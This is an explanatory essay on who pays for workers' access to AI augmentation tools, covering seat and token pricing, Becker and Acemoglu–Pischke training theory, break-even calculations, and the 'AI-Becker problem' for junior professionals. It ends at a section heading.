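# Who pays for workers' access to AI augmentation, and who is left out

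## What access to AI augmentation consists of, and who can pay for it

AI augmentation is the use of artificial intelligence to increase what a worker can do, rather than to do the work in the worker's place. A bookkeeper is using augmentation when an AI assistant searches a ledger for errors and the bookkeeper decides which entries to correct. If software closes the firm's books with no bookkeeper involved, the firm has automated the job. The same product can serve both purposes, so the difference depends mostly on how a firm organises the work and only partly on what it buys.

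Most of these products are general-purpose assistants built on large language models, which are programs that produce text, computer code and other output in response to written instructions. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Copilot, which Microsoft sells alongside its office software. These assistants increasingly also act as agents, which means a worker can hand over a task of several steps, such as submitting an expense report or updating a customer record, and the software carries it out with little supervision.

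AI tools take a lot of computing to run and practice to use well, and someone has to pay for both. Employers are the obvious candidates because they get the extra output, but they have long had reasons to hesitate over paying for skills that workers can take to another job.

### The four parts of access

Access to AI augmentation has four parts: the tool, permission to use it, training to use it well, and paid time to learn. A worker can have one without the others.

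A worker's access to AI augmentation depends partly on which version of a tool they have. According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, in June 2026 the free plan of ChatGPT limited messages and file uploads, took in only about twelve pages of text at a time, left out the stronger reasoning models, and had no connection to a company's internal tools. The business plan linked ChatGPT to the places where firms keep their work, such as Microsoft 365, Google Drive and Slack. For an office worker, this connection may matter as much as the quality of the model, because an assistant that cannot open the firm's files can help only with what the worker copies into it.

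Employers control permission to use AI at work, partly through software settings and partly through workplace policy. According to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*, each paid seat on its plan for teams belongs to one named person and cannot be shared, and administrators can set what each role may do and, in some cases, how much each person may spend. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains that staff at large firms that use ChatGPT can choose only among the models enabled in their firm's workspace. As a matter of policy, a law firm may forbid its staff to put client documents into any assistant it has not approved, so even a paralegal with an excellent personal subscription cannot use it on those documents. One practical reason for such rules is that OpenAI may train its models on conversations from the free plan unless the user opts out, whereas it excludes business customers'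 data by default.

Training covers how to write instructions, which tasks to hand over, how to check the output, and what information to keep out of the tool. Some workers get formal AI training from their employer, and others learn by trial and error. Training material need not cost much. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* points customers to guided onboarding and a gallery of ready-made prompts, and other vendors publish their own guides.

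Time to learn is harder to get. A worker who learns during the working day produces less, and the employer still pays the wage. If the employer doesn't allow this, the worker has to learn unpaid in the evening, and people with small children or a second job have few free evenings.

### What the tools cost

Vendors charge for AI tools by the seat, by usage, or by a mixture of the two.

A seat, or licence, is one worker's paid right to use a product, usually bought by the month. According to OpenAI's *Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business* (2026), a standard ChatGPT Business seat costs $25 a month, or $20 a month if the firm pays by the year. A premium seat, which allows five times as much use, costs $125 a month, or $100 if paid by the year. Anthropic charges the same prices for the equivalent seats on its Team plan. Microsoft sells Copilot to large organisations as an addition to their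 office software for $30 per user per month, on a yearly contract. The list price for smaller businesses is $21, which a promotion cuts to $18 until the end of December 2026.

Each seat on these team plans includes a limited amount of use. A worker who reaches the limit has to wait for it to reset unless the firm pays for more.

Usage-based charges rise with the amount of computing a tool uses. Vendors quote prices per million tokens, which are fragments of text equal to about three quarters of an English word each. They charge one rate for input, the text that goes into the model, and a higher rate for output, the text the model produces. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model, released in November 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For most everyday work, Anthropic recommends a cheaper model, Claude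 Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20.

The bill for a piece of work is the number of input tokens times the input rate, plus the number of output tokens times the output rate. Text that the model has recently processed and stored costs much less the second time. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, or very roughly 37,000 words in and 11,000 words out. The table prices this session at the autumn 2026 list rates of five models. The OpenAI rates come from the rate card it publishes for large customers.

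| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Tokens for the one-hour session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 | about $0.01 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4 | $20 | $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $50 | $1.25 |

The comparison is rough, since two models rarely use the same number of tokens on the same job, and Anthropic charges an extra eight cents an hour when it hosts the agent. Still, the most expensive model costs a hundred times as much per token as the cheapest, so the choice of model can affect a firm's bill more than the number of workers who use one.

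A dollar for an hour of coding is little next to a programmer's wage, but agents can raise the bill. Anthropic markets Fable 5.2 as able to work on a problem for days and to coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, each of which uses its own tokens. A thousand agents that each used as much as the sample session would cost $1,000, and a single worker's instruction might set them all running. A manager can budget for a seat because its price is fixed, but usage has no natural ceiling, so vendors offer spending caps.

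Many business plans now combine a fee per seat with charges by use. Microsoft includes chat and the assistant inside its office programs in the seat price, and charges by use for work that a person hands off to an agent. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* describes a plan for large organisations in which the seat fee covers only access to the platform and the firm pays separately for every token. Administrators can set a limit for each user. Under such a plan, the number of seats is a poor measure of how much AI a firm's workers can use, because two people with identical seats may have very different limits.

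Learning to use an AI tool may cost more than the tool itself. If a worker on $30 an hour spends one hour a week for three months learning to use an assistant, the employer pays $390 in wages for those thirteen hours, whereas a standard seat costs $240 for a whole year at the annual rate. These figures are only an illustration, and heavy use of agents could easily make the tool the larger expense. Still, a firm that buys seats for everybody may have paid for the smaller part of access.

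### Who can pay

The simplest arrangement is employer-provided access, meaning a tool for work that the employer supplies or pays for. Workers in the same firm may still get different access. OpenAI promotes mixing standard and premium seats within a firm and reassigning them as needs change. Anthropic recommends premium seats for "power users", so someone in management has to decide who counts as one. Small firms also face minimum purchases. Anthropic sells its Team plan to groups of two or more and requires at least 20 seats for its Enterprise plan, or 50 if the customer buys through the sales team.

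Workers can also buy AI tools for work with their own money (self-paid access), as freelancers normally do. The individual plans with the highest usage limits cost far more than a standard business seat. OpenAI offers its Pro plan at $100 and $200 a month, and Anthropic listed its Max plan from $100 a month in January 2026. Both companies sell cheaper individual plans with less usage.

A firm that offers good training can also offer a lower starting wage or a smaller raise the following year, and a worker who accepts has paid for part of the training without being billed for it. Economists use the term cost-sharing for splitting the cost of training between employer and worker, including any part the worker pays through lower wages. That part is hard to observe because a low wage can have many other causes.

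The AI company pays when it gives away a limited version. ChatGPT has a free plan, and Microsoft includes Copilot Chat, a basic web assistant, at no extra cost in eligible office subscriptions. A free plan can attract users who later pay, and Menaguale (2026) argues more generally that technology suppliers may invest in cutting workers' training costs because having more skilled users increases adoption. Advertisers may also cover a little of the cost, since OpenAI says its inexpensive Go plan may carry advertisements.

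Finally, the state can give grants to employers, tax relief on training, vouchers to workers or free courses at public colleges. It is also a large employer, so it has to make the same decision about its own teachers, nurses and clerks as any firm does about its staff.

These payers cannot fully replace one another. A worker with enough money can buy a subscription and a course, and a government can fund the course, but normally only an employer can give its employees permission to use the tool on its work and paid hours to learn it. Someone whose employer refuses can still learn a great deal at home, though perhaps not on the documents and systems used in the job.

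### General skills, specific skills and poaching

Whether an employer will pay for training depends heavily on where else the worker could use it, and economists divide skills accordingly.

A general skill, such as writing good instructions for a widely sold AI assistant, raises a worker's output equally at many employers. A marketing assistant who has learned to give Copilot the right background, ask for a draft in a usable form and spot invented statistics in the result can do the same at any other company that has Copilot, and probably with a competing product.

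A specific skill raises a worker's output only at the present employer. Many firms now run AI agents that draw on their own records. Microsoft gives examples of agents that query personnel, customer and financial databases, and it lets firms build agents for internal use. Suppose an insurer has one agent that reads its claims database and another that drafts letters to customers. An experienced clerk may know that the first agent misses claims that predate a change of computer system, and that the second therefore sometimes writes to people whose cases are already settled. That knowledge saves the insurer money every week but is worth nothing to a rival with different agents and databases.

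Skills are often partly general and partly specific to one firm. The clerk who learned those quirks also learned to be suspicious of an agent's output, which is useful anywhere. A course on an AI assistant may teach both how to write instructions and how to use the firm's own templates.

Poaching is the hiring of a worker whose training another employer paid for. *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent newsletter essay on AI and the training of junior staff, gives the example of JPMorgan hiring analysts whom Goldman Sachs has spent heavily to train. Poaching in this sense involves no wrongdoing. The analyst may have answered an advertisement, and the second bank may not know who paid for the training. Employers worry about poaching mainly when skills are general, since a rival has little reason to pay extra for knowledge that is useful only inside another firm. Turnover, the rate at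 which workers leave an employer, also matters because workers take their skills with them whatever their reason for leaving.

Much of what a worker learns about a widely sold AI assistant seems to be general skill, and much of the cost of learning it is working time. Will employers pay for this learning, and if not, which workers will go without it?

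## What economic theory says about who pays for training

Economists have traditionally held that workers pay for their own general skills. They still start from Gary Becker's argument in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), and much of the later theory is about why so many employers pay anyway.

### Why workers would pay for general skills

Becker assumed a competitive labour market, in which many firms bid for the same workers and workers lose nothing by changing jobs. Workers would then earn the full value of what they produce, because a firm that paid less would lose its staff to rivals and one that paid more would lose money.

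Suppose a bookkeeping course costs $2,000 and raises a clerk's output by $6,000 a year at any firm in town. Once the clerk has taken it, other firms will offer $6,000 a year more, because the skill is worth that much to them. The clerk's employer has to match the offer or lose the clerk. Either way it gets none of the gain, so it won't pay for the course.

The clerk gets all of the gain and can pay for the course by accepting a lower wage during the training. If the clerk produced $40,000 a year before the course, the firm can pay $38,000 in the year of the course and $46,000 in later years. The firm loses nothing, even if the clerk quits the day after the course ends. In this account, firms are willing to provide general training as long as the trainee pays for it.

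The cost of training includes lost output as well as fees, and Becker treated a fee and a pay cut as the same burden. A trainee who could earn $1,000 and whose training costs $800 has $200 left whether they pay a fee or accept a lower wage.

His example of an employer that ignored this logic was the American military. It paid for much of its recruits' training in skills that civilians also use, such as flying and machine repair, and then paid skilled people less than civilian employers did. It found recruiting people for skilled jobs much easier than re-enlisting them. Well over 90% of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

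In 1912 Arthur Pigou argued that poaching would lead firms to train too little, as Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) recount in *Beyond Becker*, a survey of the theory. Becker replied that workers own their skills, unlike unpatented inventions, because nobody can use a skill without the worker's consent. In his view, workers therefore have good reason to pay for their training, and poaching hurts only firms that failed to pass the cost on to them.

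Specific skills, by contrast, raise a worker's output only at the firm that teaches them. An insurer could pay to teach a clerk its own filing system and keep the extra output without raising the clerk's wage, since no rival would offer the clerk more. But a clerk who earns only the going rate has little reason to stay, and the insurer loses its investment if the clerk quits. If the clerk had paid instead, a layoff would wipe out the clerk's investment. Becker concluded that the firm and the worker share both the cost and the return. The firm pays the trained clerk somewhat more than other firms would, which discourages quitting, and recovers part of the cost through a lower wage during training.

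His formula covers both kinds of skill. Let M be what the worker could produce without taking time out for training, C the full cost of the training, and a the share of the return that goes to the firm. The wage during training is then

W = M − (1 − a)C.

When a skill is purely general, the trainee's wage falls by the whole cost of the training. The more specific the skill is to one firm, the more that firm pays. A skill that is useful throughout one trade, such as carpentry, counts as general because no single firm could easily collect the return on teaching it.

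If a worker could sign a contract to stay for ten years at an agreed wage, the firm could recover the cost of any training, however general. Becker noted that such contracts were rare in the United States, largely because courts considered them a form of involuntary servitude. He also noted that an unhappy worker could always do the job badly until the employer ended the contract.

### Why workers may be unable to pay

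It is hard for someone without savings to live on a lower wage during training. Most people would rather spread the cost over the years in which they earn more, but that requires a loan, and a skill is poor security. A bank can't repossess a bookkeeping course as it could a van, and courts have disapproved of contracts that come close to pledging a person's labour. Becker therefore expected families to finance much of their training themselves, and richer families to invest more than poorer ones. The return on training is also uncertain, and a person who needs cash quickly cannot sell a skill.

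Minimum wages limit how much pay a worker can give up in exchange for training. Suppose the minimum is $12 an hour and a trainee's output is worth $12.50. The wage can fall by only 50 cents an hour, or about $1,000 over a full working year, which covers half the cost of the bookkeeping course. For this reason, some American minimum-wage laws permit a lower rate for trainees.

Acemoglu and Pischke stress in *Beyond Becker* that workers must also trust the employer to train them. The employer controls the worker's time, so it could promise training in return for a low wage and then assign the worker ordinary tasks. Much training consists of advice and practice, which are hard to specify in a contract or verify in court. Outside agencies and works councils (elected staff bodies) monitor German apprenticeships partly to ensure that employers provide the promised training.

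In a competitive market, employers have no reason to pay for training, even when workers cannot afford it, because they would then have to pay the trained workers the full value of the skill. Training that workers cannot pay for therefore does not happen, even if it would have been worth several times its cost.

### When an employer gains from general skills

Employers sometimes pay for general skills, though. For example, temporary help agencies in the United States taught computer and typing skills to people they then placed with many different client firms. In the lecture note *Theories of the Provision and Payment of General Skills Training*, Autor (2003) puts the cost at about $150 per trainee. The agency paid this before the trainee had worked a day, and the trainee had no obligation to work for the agency.

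German apprenticeships teach largely general skills, with a regulated curriculum and outside examiners. Based on a 1991 survey, the yearly cost to the firm per apprentice, after subtracting the value of the apprentice's work, was estimated at nearly 18,000 marks. The estimate depends on the values assigned to the apprentice's output and part-time trainers' time. Under the most cautious assumptions Acemoglu and Pischke considered, the average firm made a net gain, but firms with 500 or more employees still lost about 7,500 marks a year on each apprentice.

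The economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained such cases by dropping the assumption of a competitive labour market. Their main model appears in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999). Let f be the value of the worker's yearly output and v the outside wage, meaning what the worker could expect to earn after leaving. When changing jobs is costly or risky, v is lower than f, and the two sides bargain over the difference. If b is the worker's bargaining share, a number between 0 and 1, the worker earns

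v + b(f − v)

and the firm keeps

(1 − b)(f − v).

A firm can profit from its workers in this way and still have no reason to train them. If a worker would lose $5,000 a year by changing jobs, with or without training, then training raises f and v by the same amount. The gap stays at $5,000, and the firm earns as much from an untrained worker as from a trained one. This is true even if nobody ever leaves, so low turnover alone does not lead an employer to pay for general skills.

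The employer gains from training only if it raises the worker's output by more than it raises the wage the worker could earn elsewhere. Economists call this wage compression, because the gap in pay between skilled and unskilled workers is then smaller than the gap in their output. The skill is still general, because the worker would be just as productive at another firm. But the worker cannot collect its full value by leaving, so for the employer it is like a firm-specific skill.

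A firm that can vary the amount of training will add more until the last dollar spent brings back exactly one dollar to the firm. If q is turnover, f′ and v′ are the increases in output and in the outside wage from a little more training, and c′ is the cost of providing it, the firm stops where

(1 − q)(1 − b)(f′ − v′) = c′.

The efficient amount of training is larger than the amount the firm chooses in nearly every case. It is the amount at which the full increase in output from a little more training equals the added cost (f′ = c′). The firm leaves out the gains that go to the worker and those lost when trained workers quit.

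### A worked example

In a less competitive market, the same $2,000 bookkeeping course still raises the clerk's output by $6,000 a year, but it raises the outside wage by only $3,000. With b = 0.5, the firm and the clerk split the other $3,000 equally, so the clerk's pay rises by $4,500 and the firm gains $1,500 a year while the clerk stays.

Some clerks will leave. This example assumes that the skill pays off for two years, that clerks who leave do so before producing that year's gain, and that interest is negligible. If 20% leave each year, the firm still employs 80% of the clerks it trained in the first year and 64% in the second. Its average return per trained clerk is $1,200 + $960 = $2,160, which is more than the course cost, so the firm pays for the training. If 40% leave each year, only 60% and then 36% remain. The return is $900 + $540 = $1,440, and the firm does not pay. The firm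 breaks even when about 24% leave each year.

The table varies the other numbers.

| Yearly turnover | Rise in outside wage | Worker's share, b | Firm's yearly gain from a clerk who stays | Average return over two years | Does the firm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3,000 | 0.5 | $1,500 | $2,160 | Yes |
| 40% | $3,000 | 0.5 | $1,500 | $1,440 | No |
| 40% | $3,000 | 0.3 | $2,100 | $2,016 | Yes, barely |
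| 20% | $4,500 | 0.5 | $750 | $1,080 | No |
| 20% | $6,000 | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | No |

The last row is the competitive market again. In the fourth row, the outside wage rises by less than output, but the firm still refuses to pay for the training, so some wage compression may not be enough.

The firm is more willing to train when the worker's bargaining position is weaker, as the third row shows. Acemoglu and Pischke cite estimates of the worker's share that run from 0.003 to 0.3, so the even split in the example may be generous to workers. Autor explains that the firm has already paid for the training by the time the two sides negotiate the wage, so the worker can claim part of the return without having paid any of the cost. A firm that foresees this trains less, so workers with a strong bargaining position may end up with a larger share of a smaller gain.

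The two-year limit also matters. At 40% turnover and an even split, the firm would get its $2,000 back only in the fifth year, and only if the skill stayed useful that long.

The firm's refusal at 40% turnover causes a large overall loss, because the course would have added $12,000 to output over two years wherever the clerk worked. Later employers would have got $6,000 of that extra output for $3,000 of extra pay, but the first employer ignores that gain when it decides whether to train. Acemoglu and Pischke therefore argue that training would fall short of the efficient amount even if every worker could borrow freely. Better loans, the natural remedy in a competitive market, would not fix the shortfall.

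In the example the clerk gains three times as much from the course as the firm does, and might well pay for it. Acemoglu and Pischke worked out who bears the cost when both sides can afford it. If each decides separately how much to contribute, the side that would choose more training on its own pays for all of it, and the other gets as much as it wants for free. If firms instead compete for recruits by offering a wage and a course together, the firm contributes by paying a higher starting wage than it would in a competitive market, and it tends to contribute more when wages are more compressed. A clerk with savings would probably pay under the first arrangement, so the employer's willingness to pay matters most for clerks who cannot afford the course.

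### What holds back the outside wage

A worker who quits may be unemployed for a while, and the next employer will want a share of their output. Suppose the worker has an 80% chance of finding a job and would receive half of their output there. Each extra dollar of output then adds only 40 cents to what the worker can expect to earn after quitting, leaving aside unemployment benefit, so more skilled workers have more to lose by quitting.

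In Acemoglu and Pischke's search model, rival firms do not approach trained workers directly, because the present employer would respond to the offer. The bidding would push the wage up to the worker's full output, so the rival could not recover the cost of finding the worker.

An employer also learns things about its staff that other firms cannot see. Acemoglu and Pischke built a theory on this in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), and their 1999 article gives a simplified version. In it, a firm trains all its recruits and then learns which of them are able. It offers the able ones just enough to keep them and lets the others go. The job seekers available to outside firms therefore include many weak workers and a few able ones who left for personal reasons. Outside firms cannot tell them apart, so they offer everyone a wage that reflects the group's average ability.

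Suppose half of all recruits are able, training is useless to the other half, and 20% of the able ones leave for personal reasons. Out of 100 recruits, 60 end up on the market, the 50 who are not able and 10 who are. Each extra dollar that training adds to an able worker's output then raises the outside wage by about 17 cents, and the firm keeps the other 83 cents or so on every able worker who stays. A rival that bids for particular workers faces the "winner's curse", because the present employer lets a worker go only when the rival has offered more than the worker is worth.

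The result depends on training being more useful to more able workers than to less able ones. If a course added the same amount to everybody's output, outside firms would raise their offers by that full amount and the employer would gain nothing. Autor says the theory cannot establish whether the assumption is reasonable.

Some evidence that workers' ability is hidden from other employers comes from German apprentices who left their training firms because they were drafted into the army. Other employers could see that the draft was the reason and that the firms had not let them go. These apprentices later earned more than those who stayed and more than those who left for other reasons, as one would expect if leaving normally counts against a worker.

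Low turnover can also sustain itself because employers know more about their own workers' ability than other firms do. Where few able workers quit, other firms suspect that job changers are less able and make them poor offers, so even able workers stay. Employers can then recover the cost of training, so they provide it. Where many able workers quit, outside offers are good, so still more workers quit and employers train little. A numerical example in *Beyond Becker* shows that both outcomes are possible with the same workers and training costs. In one, 86% of able workers quit and no firm trains. In the other, 5% quit and every firm trains. Acemoglu and Pischke compare the United States to the first case and Germany to the second. In the data they cite, the typical American man had held six jobs after ten years of work, and the typical German one or two.

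Other employers may also be unable to tell whether a worker has been trained at all. They will then pay little for the training, which makes the first employer more willing to provide it. A recognised certificate would let the worker earn more elsewhere, so it may lead some employers to stop paying for training.

Specific skills can also hold down the wage other firms offer. A clerk who already knows a firm's customers may get more out of the bookkeeping course than a newcomer would, but other firms will pay only for what the course adds to a newcomer's work, so the current employer keeps part of the difference. Good equipment can have the same effect if rival firms lack it. Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002), in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, likewise found that an employer able to give specific training has more reason to invest in general training.

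Minimum wages stop some workers from paying for their own training, but they can also give employers a reason to pay for it. If workers would lose $3 an hour by changing jobs, whatever their skill, an employer with no minimum wage to meet would pay each of them $3 less than their hourly output and gain nothing by training them. With a minimum wage of $13, a worker who produces $14 an hour earns $13, and the firm keeps $1. If training raises the worker's output to $16, the wage stays at $13 and the firm keeps $3. Above $16, the wage has to rise with output, so the firm gains nothing from further training.

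A minimum wage can lead an employer to pay for training only if the employer already had some margin on the worker, since a competitive firm would not hire someone who produced less than the minimum. Acemoglu and Pischke show that if workers were previously paying for their own training, a new minimum wage may shift the cost to the firm but cannot increase the amount of training, and may reduce it.

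Unions can compress wages in a similar way. In the model, a union sets one wage for all its members before the firm decides how much to train them. Because the wage doesn't depend on training, the firm keeps every dollar that training adds, so it chooses the efficient amount. The union sets the wage high enough to take the profit. Trained workers still earn less than they produce, which gives other firms a reason to poach them, so the arrangement may need something else to discourage workers from moving. Becker's model predicts that both institutions reduce training, because a worker who pays for training gains less from it when wages are compressed.

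Some employers may pay for training to recruit workers. Temporary help agencies told Autor in interviews that free courses attracted skilled and motivated applicants and let the agencies test them. Bhaskar and Holden argue that firms will also pay for general training to attract better workers if they cannot match pay to each worker's ability, perhaps because their pay scales are rigid. These firms may even provide more of it than is efficient.

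### Is wage compression necessary?

Booth and Zoega argued in a 2001 paper that wage compression can make firms more willing to pay for general training, but that firms may pay without it. Their published article, *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* (2004), bases this argument on a distinction between absolute and relative compression. Acemoglu and Pischke's condition concerns the gap between output and wages in dollars. According to Booth and Zoega, economists usually mean the ratio when they say that wages are compressed.

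A firm may pay for training even when there is no relative wage compression. Suppose a clerk produces $40,000 a year and could earn $30,000 elsewhere, and a course raises both figures by a tenth, to $44,000 and $33,000. The outside wage is still three quarters of output, so no relative compression has taken place. But the gap between the two has grown from $10,000 to $11,000, so the employer can gain from the course.

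The dollar condition still holds despite this objection, at least in the simple model, because an employer that has to recover its costs from the worker's output needs the dollar gap between output and pay to grow. But the objection makes ordinary pay statistics weaker evidence. Acemoglu and Pischke supported their theory by pointing out that pay was much more unequal in the United States than in Germany, where firms train more. In the mid-1980s, an American worker at the 90th percentile of pay earned about 5.6 times as much as one at the 10th, against about 2.3 times in Germany. These are ratios, and the dollar gap may still grow with training at many firms in a country with wide pay ratios. Acemoglu and Pischke also warn that small pay differences between workers do not prove that any one worker's pay would rise little after training. Tests therefore need more direct measures of how training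 affects wages, such as the training premium that Bassanini and Brunello (2008) estimated from a European household survey in *Is training more frequent when the wage premium is smaller?*

### Which workers the theory expects to miss out

In these models, workers go without general training when they cannot afford it themselves and their employers expect to keep too little of the gain to justify paying for it.

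Low-paid workers are the most likely to be unable to pay for training. They have less to live on if they take a pay cut while they learn, and their wages may already be close to the legal minimum. Well-paid workers can finance their own training, so a competitive labour market with many employers may work well for them but leave low-paid workers untrained. Low-paid workers do better if something ties them to their employer, provided the tie becomes more valuable to the employer as they learn.

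Employers have less reason to pay for training workers in high-turnover industries or on short contracts. Even a clerk who intends to stay for ten years looks like a poor investment in a trade where 40% of staff leave each year, because the employer cannot tell who will stay.

Training a part-time worker costs as much as training a full-time one, but the employer has fewer hours in which to recover the money. If the clerk in the example worked half time, every gain would halve. At 20% turnover the firm would get back $1,080 of its $2,000, so it would refuse to pay for the course. Becker made a similar point about workers paying for their own training. People who expect to spend less of their lives in paid work have less reason to do so, which he illustrated in 1962 with women.

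Young workers normally have more reason to invest in training because they can collect the return for longer, but Becker pointed out that this advantage is smaller when the skill goes out of date sooner. If training pays off for only two years, a worker of 55 has as much reason to take it as one of 25, and only people within about two years of retirement have less.

Booth and Zoega (2000), in *Why Do Firms Invest in General Training?*, also linked firms' willingness to pay to differences between "good" and "bad" firms. In their account, firms that carry out more complex tasks have more reason to pay. A worker at a firm that does only simple work would then miss out on training, even if just as able and as intent on staying as a worker elsewhere. Employers who think training pays off best with able workers have reason to choose those who already look able, and Autor notes that better-educated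 and better-paid workers do receive more training.

New technology can widen these differences. In *Beyond Becker*, Acemoglu and Pischke consider a technology that makes training more valuable for everybody but raises the productivity of educated workers more. Where wages are compressed, employers have reason to train both educated and less educated workers. In a more competitive market, educated workers invest in more training for themselves, while less educated workers, whose wages may be falling, have even less money to pay for it.

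## How the theory applies to AI tools and AI skills

Becker's argument is about skills, which workers take with them when they leave. Access to AI augmentation depends partly on skill, but also on a tool and permission to use it, which stay with the employer. The usual reasons employers hesitate to pay for training therefore hardly apply to the tool or the permission.

### What the employer keeps when a worker leaves

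Unlike the skills a clerk learns in a course, a Copilot seat stays with the firm when the clerk resigns. The firm can cancel the seat or give it to the clerk's replacement, and a rival that hires the clerk gets no use of it. Poaching is therefore no reason to refuse to buy one, though a firm may still decide against it, perhaps because the tool saves too little time or because managers worry about confidential data.

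High turnover can stop an employer from paying for a course, but it is a minor obstacle to buying a tool, partly because of when the employer pays. A firm spends $2,000 on a bookkeeping course before it sees any return, and loses part of the money if the clerk quits three months later. With a monthly subscription to a tool, it risks one month's fee. With a yearly subscription, it loses money only if it has nobody else to give the subscription to.

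Workers learn by using an AI tool, and another employer may later pay for some of what they learn. But by then the firm has already benefited from the hours the tool saved, so those savings can cover the price of the license even if the firm never earns anything from the skill. Poaching also has little bearing on whether a firm permits workers to use AI, because permission costs the firm little, and the firm both gains the extra output and bears the risk of a leak or an unnoticed error.

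Becker's argument applies to learning to use a widely sold assistant, which is a general skill, but the sums can be small. In the earlier example, thirteen hours of learning by a $30-an-hour worker cost the employer $390. If the worker then saves half an hour a week, worth $15, the firm recovers its money in 26 weeks. If it reviews pay once a year, it may profit before the worker's wage catches up with the new skill. Becker assumed that wages adjust at once, which matters much more for training that pays back in months than for a course lasting years. Even so, an employer whose staff typically leave after a few months can't count on recovering the $390.

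The value of an AI skill at other firms also depends on whether they buy the tool. Someone who has learned to direct a team of costly AI agents gains little from that skill at a firm that won't pay for agents. While few firms buy such tools, those that do can train their staff to use them without greatly raising the wage other firms would offer. This creates the gap between output and outside pay that Acemoglu and Pischke's condition requires. The gap shrinks as the tools spread, so the theory implies that early buyers have more reason to pay for training than late ones, unless something else holds wages down.

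Knowledge of a firm's own AI workflows, like the insurance clerk's knowledge of which agent misses old claims, is largely specific to that firm. An employer can therefore pay to teach it with less fear of poaching, and some employers report that AI adds to such knowledge. But an employer that worries about poaching also has reason to teach only its own workflows and leave staff to pick up the general skill on their own. Those workers may become very good at one firm's system without learning much that another firm would pay for.

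### When a tool pays for itself

Since the firm keeps the tool, its decision to buy depends on whether the tool produces more than it costs. Suppose each hour the tool saves is worth the worker's hourly labour cost, meaning wages plus payroll taxes and benefits. To break even, the tool must then save a number of hours each year equal to its yearly price divided by that hourly cost.

Copilot's list price for large organisations is $30 a month per seat, or $360 a year. Agents that cost $500 a month come to $6,000 a year. At the rates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, $500 would buy about 500 of the one-hour coding sessions priced earlier, so a full-time worker would need to keep about three running throughout working hours to spend $500 a month on them.

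| Yearly cost of the tool | Hours to save, worker costing $60 an hour | Hours to save, worker costing $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard seat, $360 | 6 (about 7 minutes a week) | 24 (about 29 minutes a week) |
| Agents, $6,000 | 100 (2 hours a week) | 400 (8 hours a week) |

A worker paid a quarter as much per hour must save four times as many hours to cover the price of the same tool. This rarely matters for a standard seat, because the lower-paid worker needs to save only half an hour a week, a modest amount for anyone who spends the day writing, searching or filling in forms. It matters a great deal for agents. An engineer could plausibly save the required two hours a week, but a clerk on $15 an hour would have to save a full working day every week. An employer that buys seats for everybody and agents only for its best-paid staff may be buying only the tools whose savings cover their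 price.

The calculation leaves out several things, some of which make the low-paid worker's case worse. Saved time doesn't always lead to more output. A receptionist who finishes the filing early, for example, still has to sit at the desk until closing time. If only half of the saved time goes into useful work, every figure in the table doubles, and the $15 worker with agents has to save 800 hours, or 40% of a 2,000-hour year.

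Learning the assistant also takes time. If both workers need thirteen paid hours for it, the $60 worker has to save 19 hours in the first year to cover the seat and the learning, and the $15 worker has to save 37. The $15 worker then needs about twice as many hours as the $60 worker, instead of four times as many, because an hour of learning takes up an hour of work at any wage. The price of the cheap seat therefore explains less of the difference between well-paid and low-paid workers than it first appears to.

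The calculation also leaves out factors that favour buying. An assistant that catches one $400 billing mistake a year covers the price of its $360 seat even if it saves no time. Large customers may negotiate discounts. At $20 a month, the price of a standard ChatGPT Business seat billed annually, the higher-paid worker needs to save only 4 hours a year and the $15 worker only 16. An hour of work may also be worth more than it costs the employer. If the $15 worker produces $20 an hour, as can happen where changing jobs is hard, the $360 seat pays for itself after 18 hours instead of 24.

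### Training that novices pay for with work

Thirteen hours with an assistant is little time next to the years that a lawyer, a banker or an engineer spends learning the job from senior colleagues. Employers have often paid for this longer training out of the work that trainees do along the way. In Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano describes a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. At 2,000 hours a year, that is $800,000 to $1.2 million, and the associate accepts a lower salary than the work would justify in return for learning the profession.

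AI can now do much of the contract review, which creates what Garicano calls the "AI-Becker problem". The firm still risks having its trained juniors poached, and their work during training no longer covers its cost. A cheap AI license for a partner may therefore remove the income that paid for an associate's training, even though the license creates no poaching risk.

Garicano and Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, had already modelled the older bargain. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) describes an expert training a novice who has no money and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. The expert teaches slowly because only the prospect of learning more keeps the novice there. Rayo told Kellogg Insight, the school's research magazine, that an expert might take ten years to teach what a novice could learn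 in one or two.

A short derivation shows how slowly. Let H be the yearly output of a fully trained worker, r the yearly discount rate, and T the length of the training in years. The novice receives nothing during training and all of their own output afterwards. At time t, a novice who knows enough to produce X a year could leave and earn that amount for ever, which is worth X/r. Staying to the end brings H a year from time T, which is worth e^(−r(T−t)) × H/r at time t. The novice stays as long as

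X ≤ H × e^(−r(T−t)).

The expert earns more from a more knowledgeable novice, so teaches right up to this limit. The novice's output then grows at the rate r, as an earlier version of *Relational Knowledge Transfers* also found. Because output grows exactly as fast as the expert discounts it, every year of the novice's work is worth the same amount today, H × e^(−rT). The expert's total return is

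T × H × e^(−rT).

A longer training period adds years of work, but the novice must then start with less knowledge, or they would leave. The two effects balance at T = 1/r. The novice's starting output is then H/e, where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. The expert gives away the knowledge that produces the first 37% or so of the final output, and the novice earns the rest by working.

### Why the threshold is Euler's number

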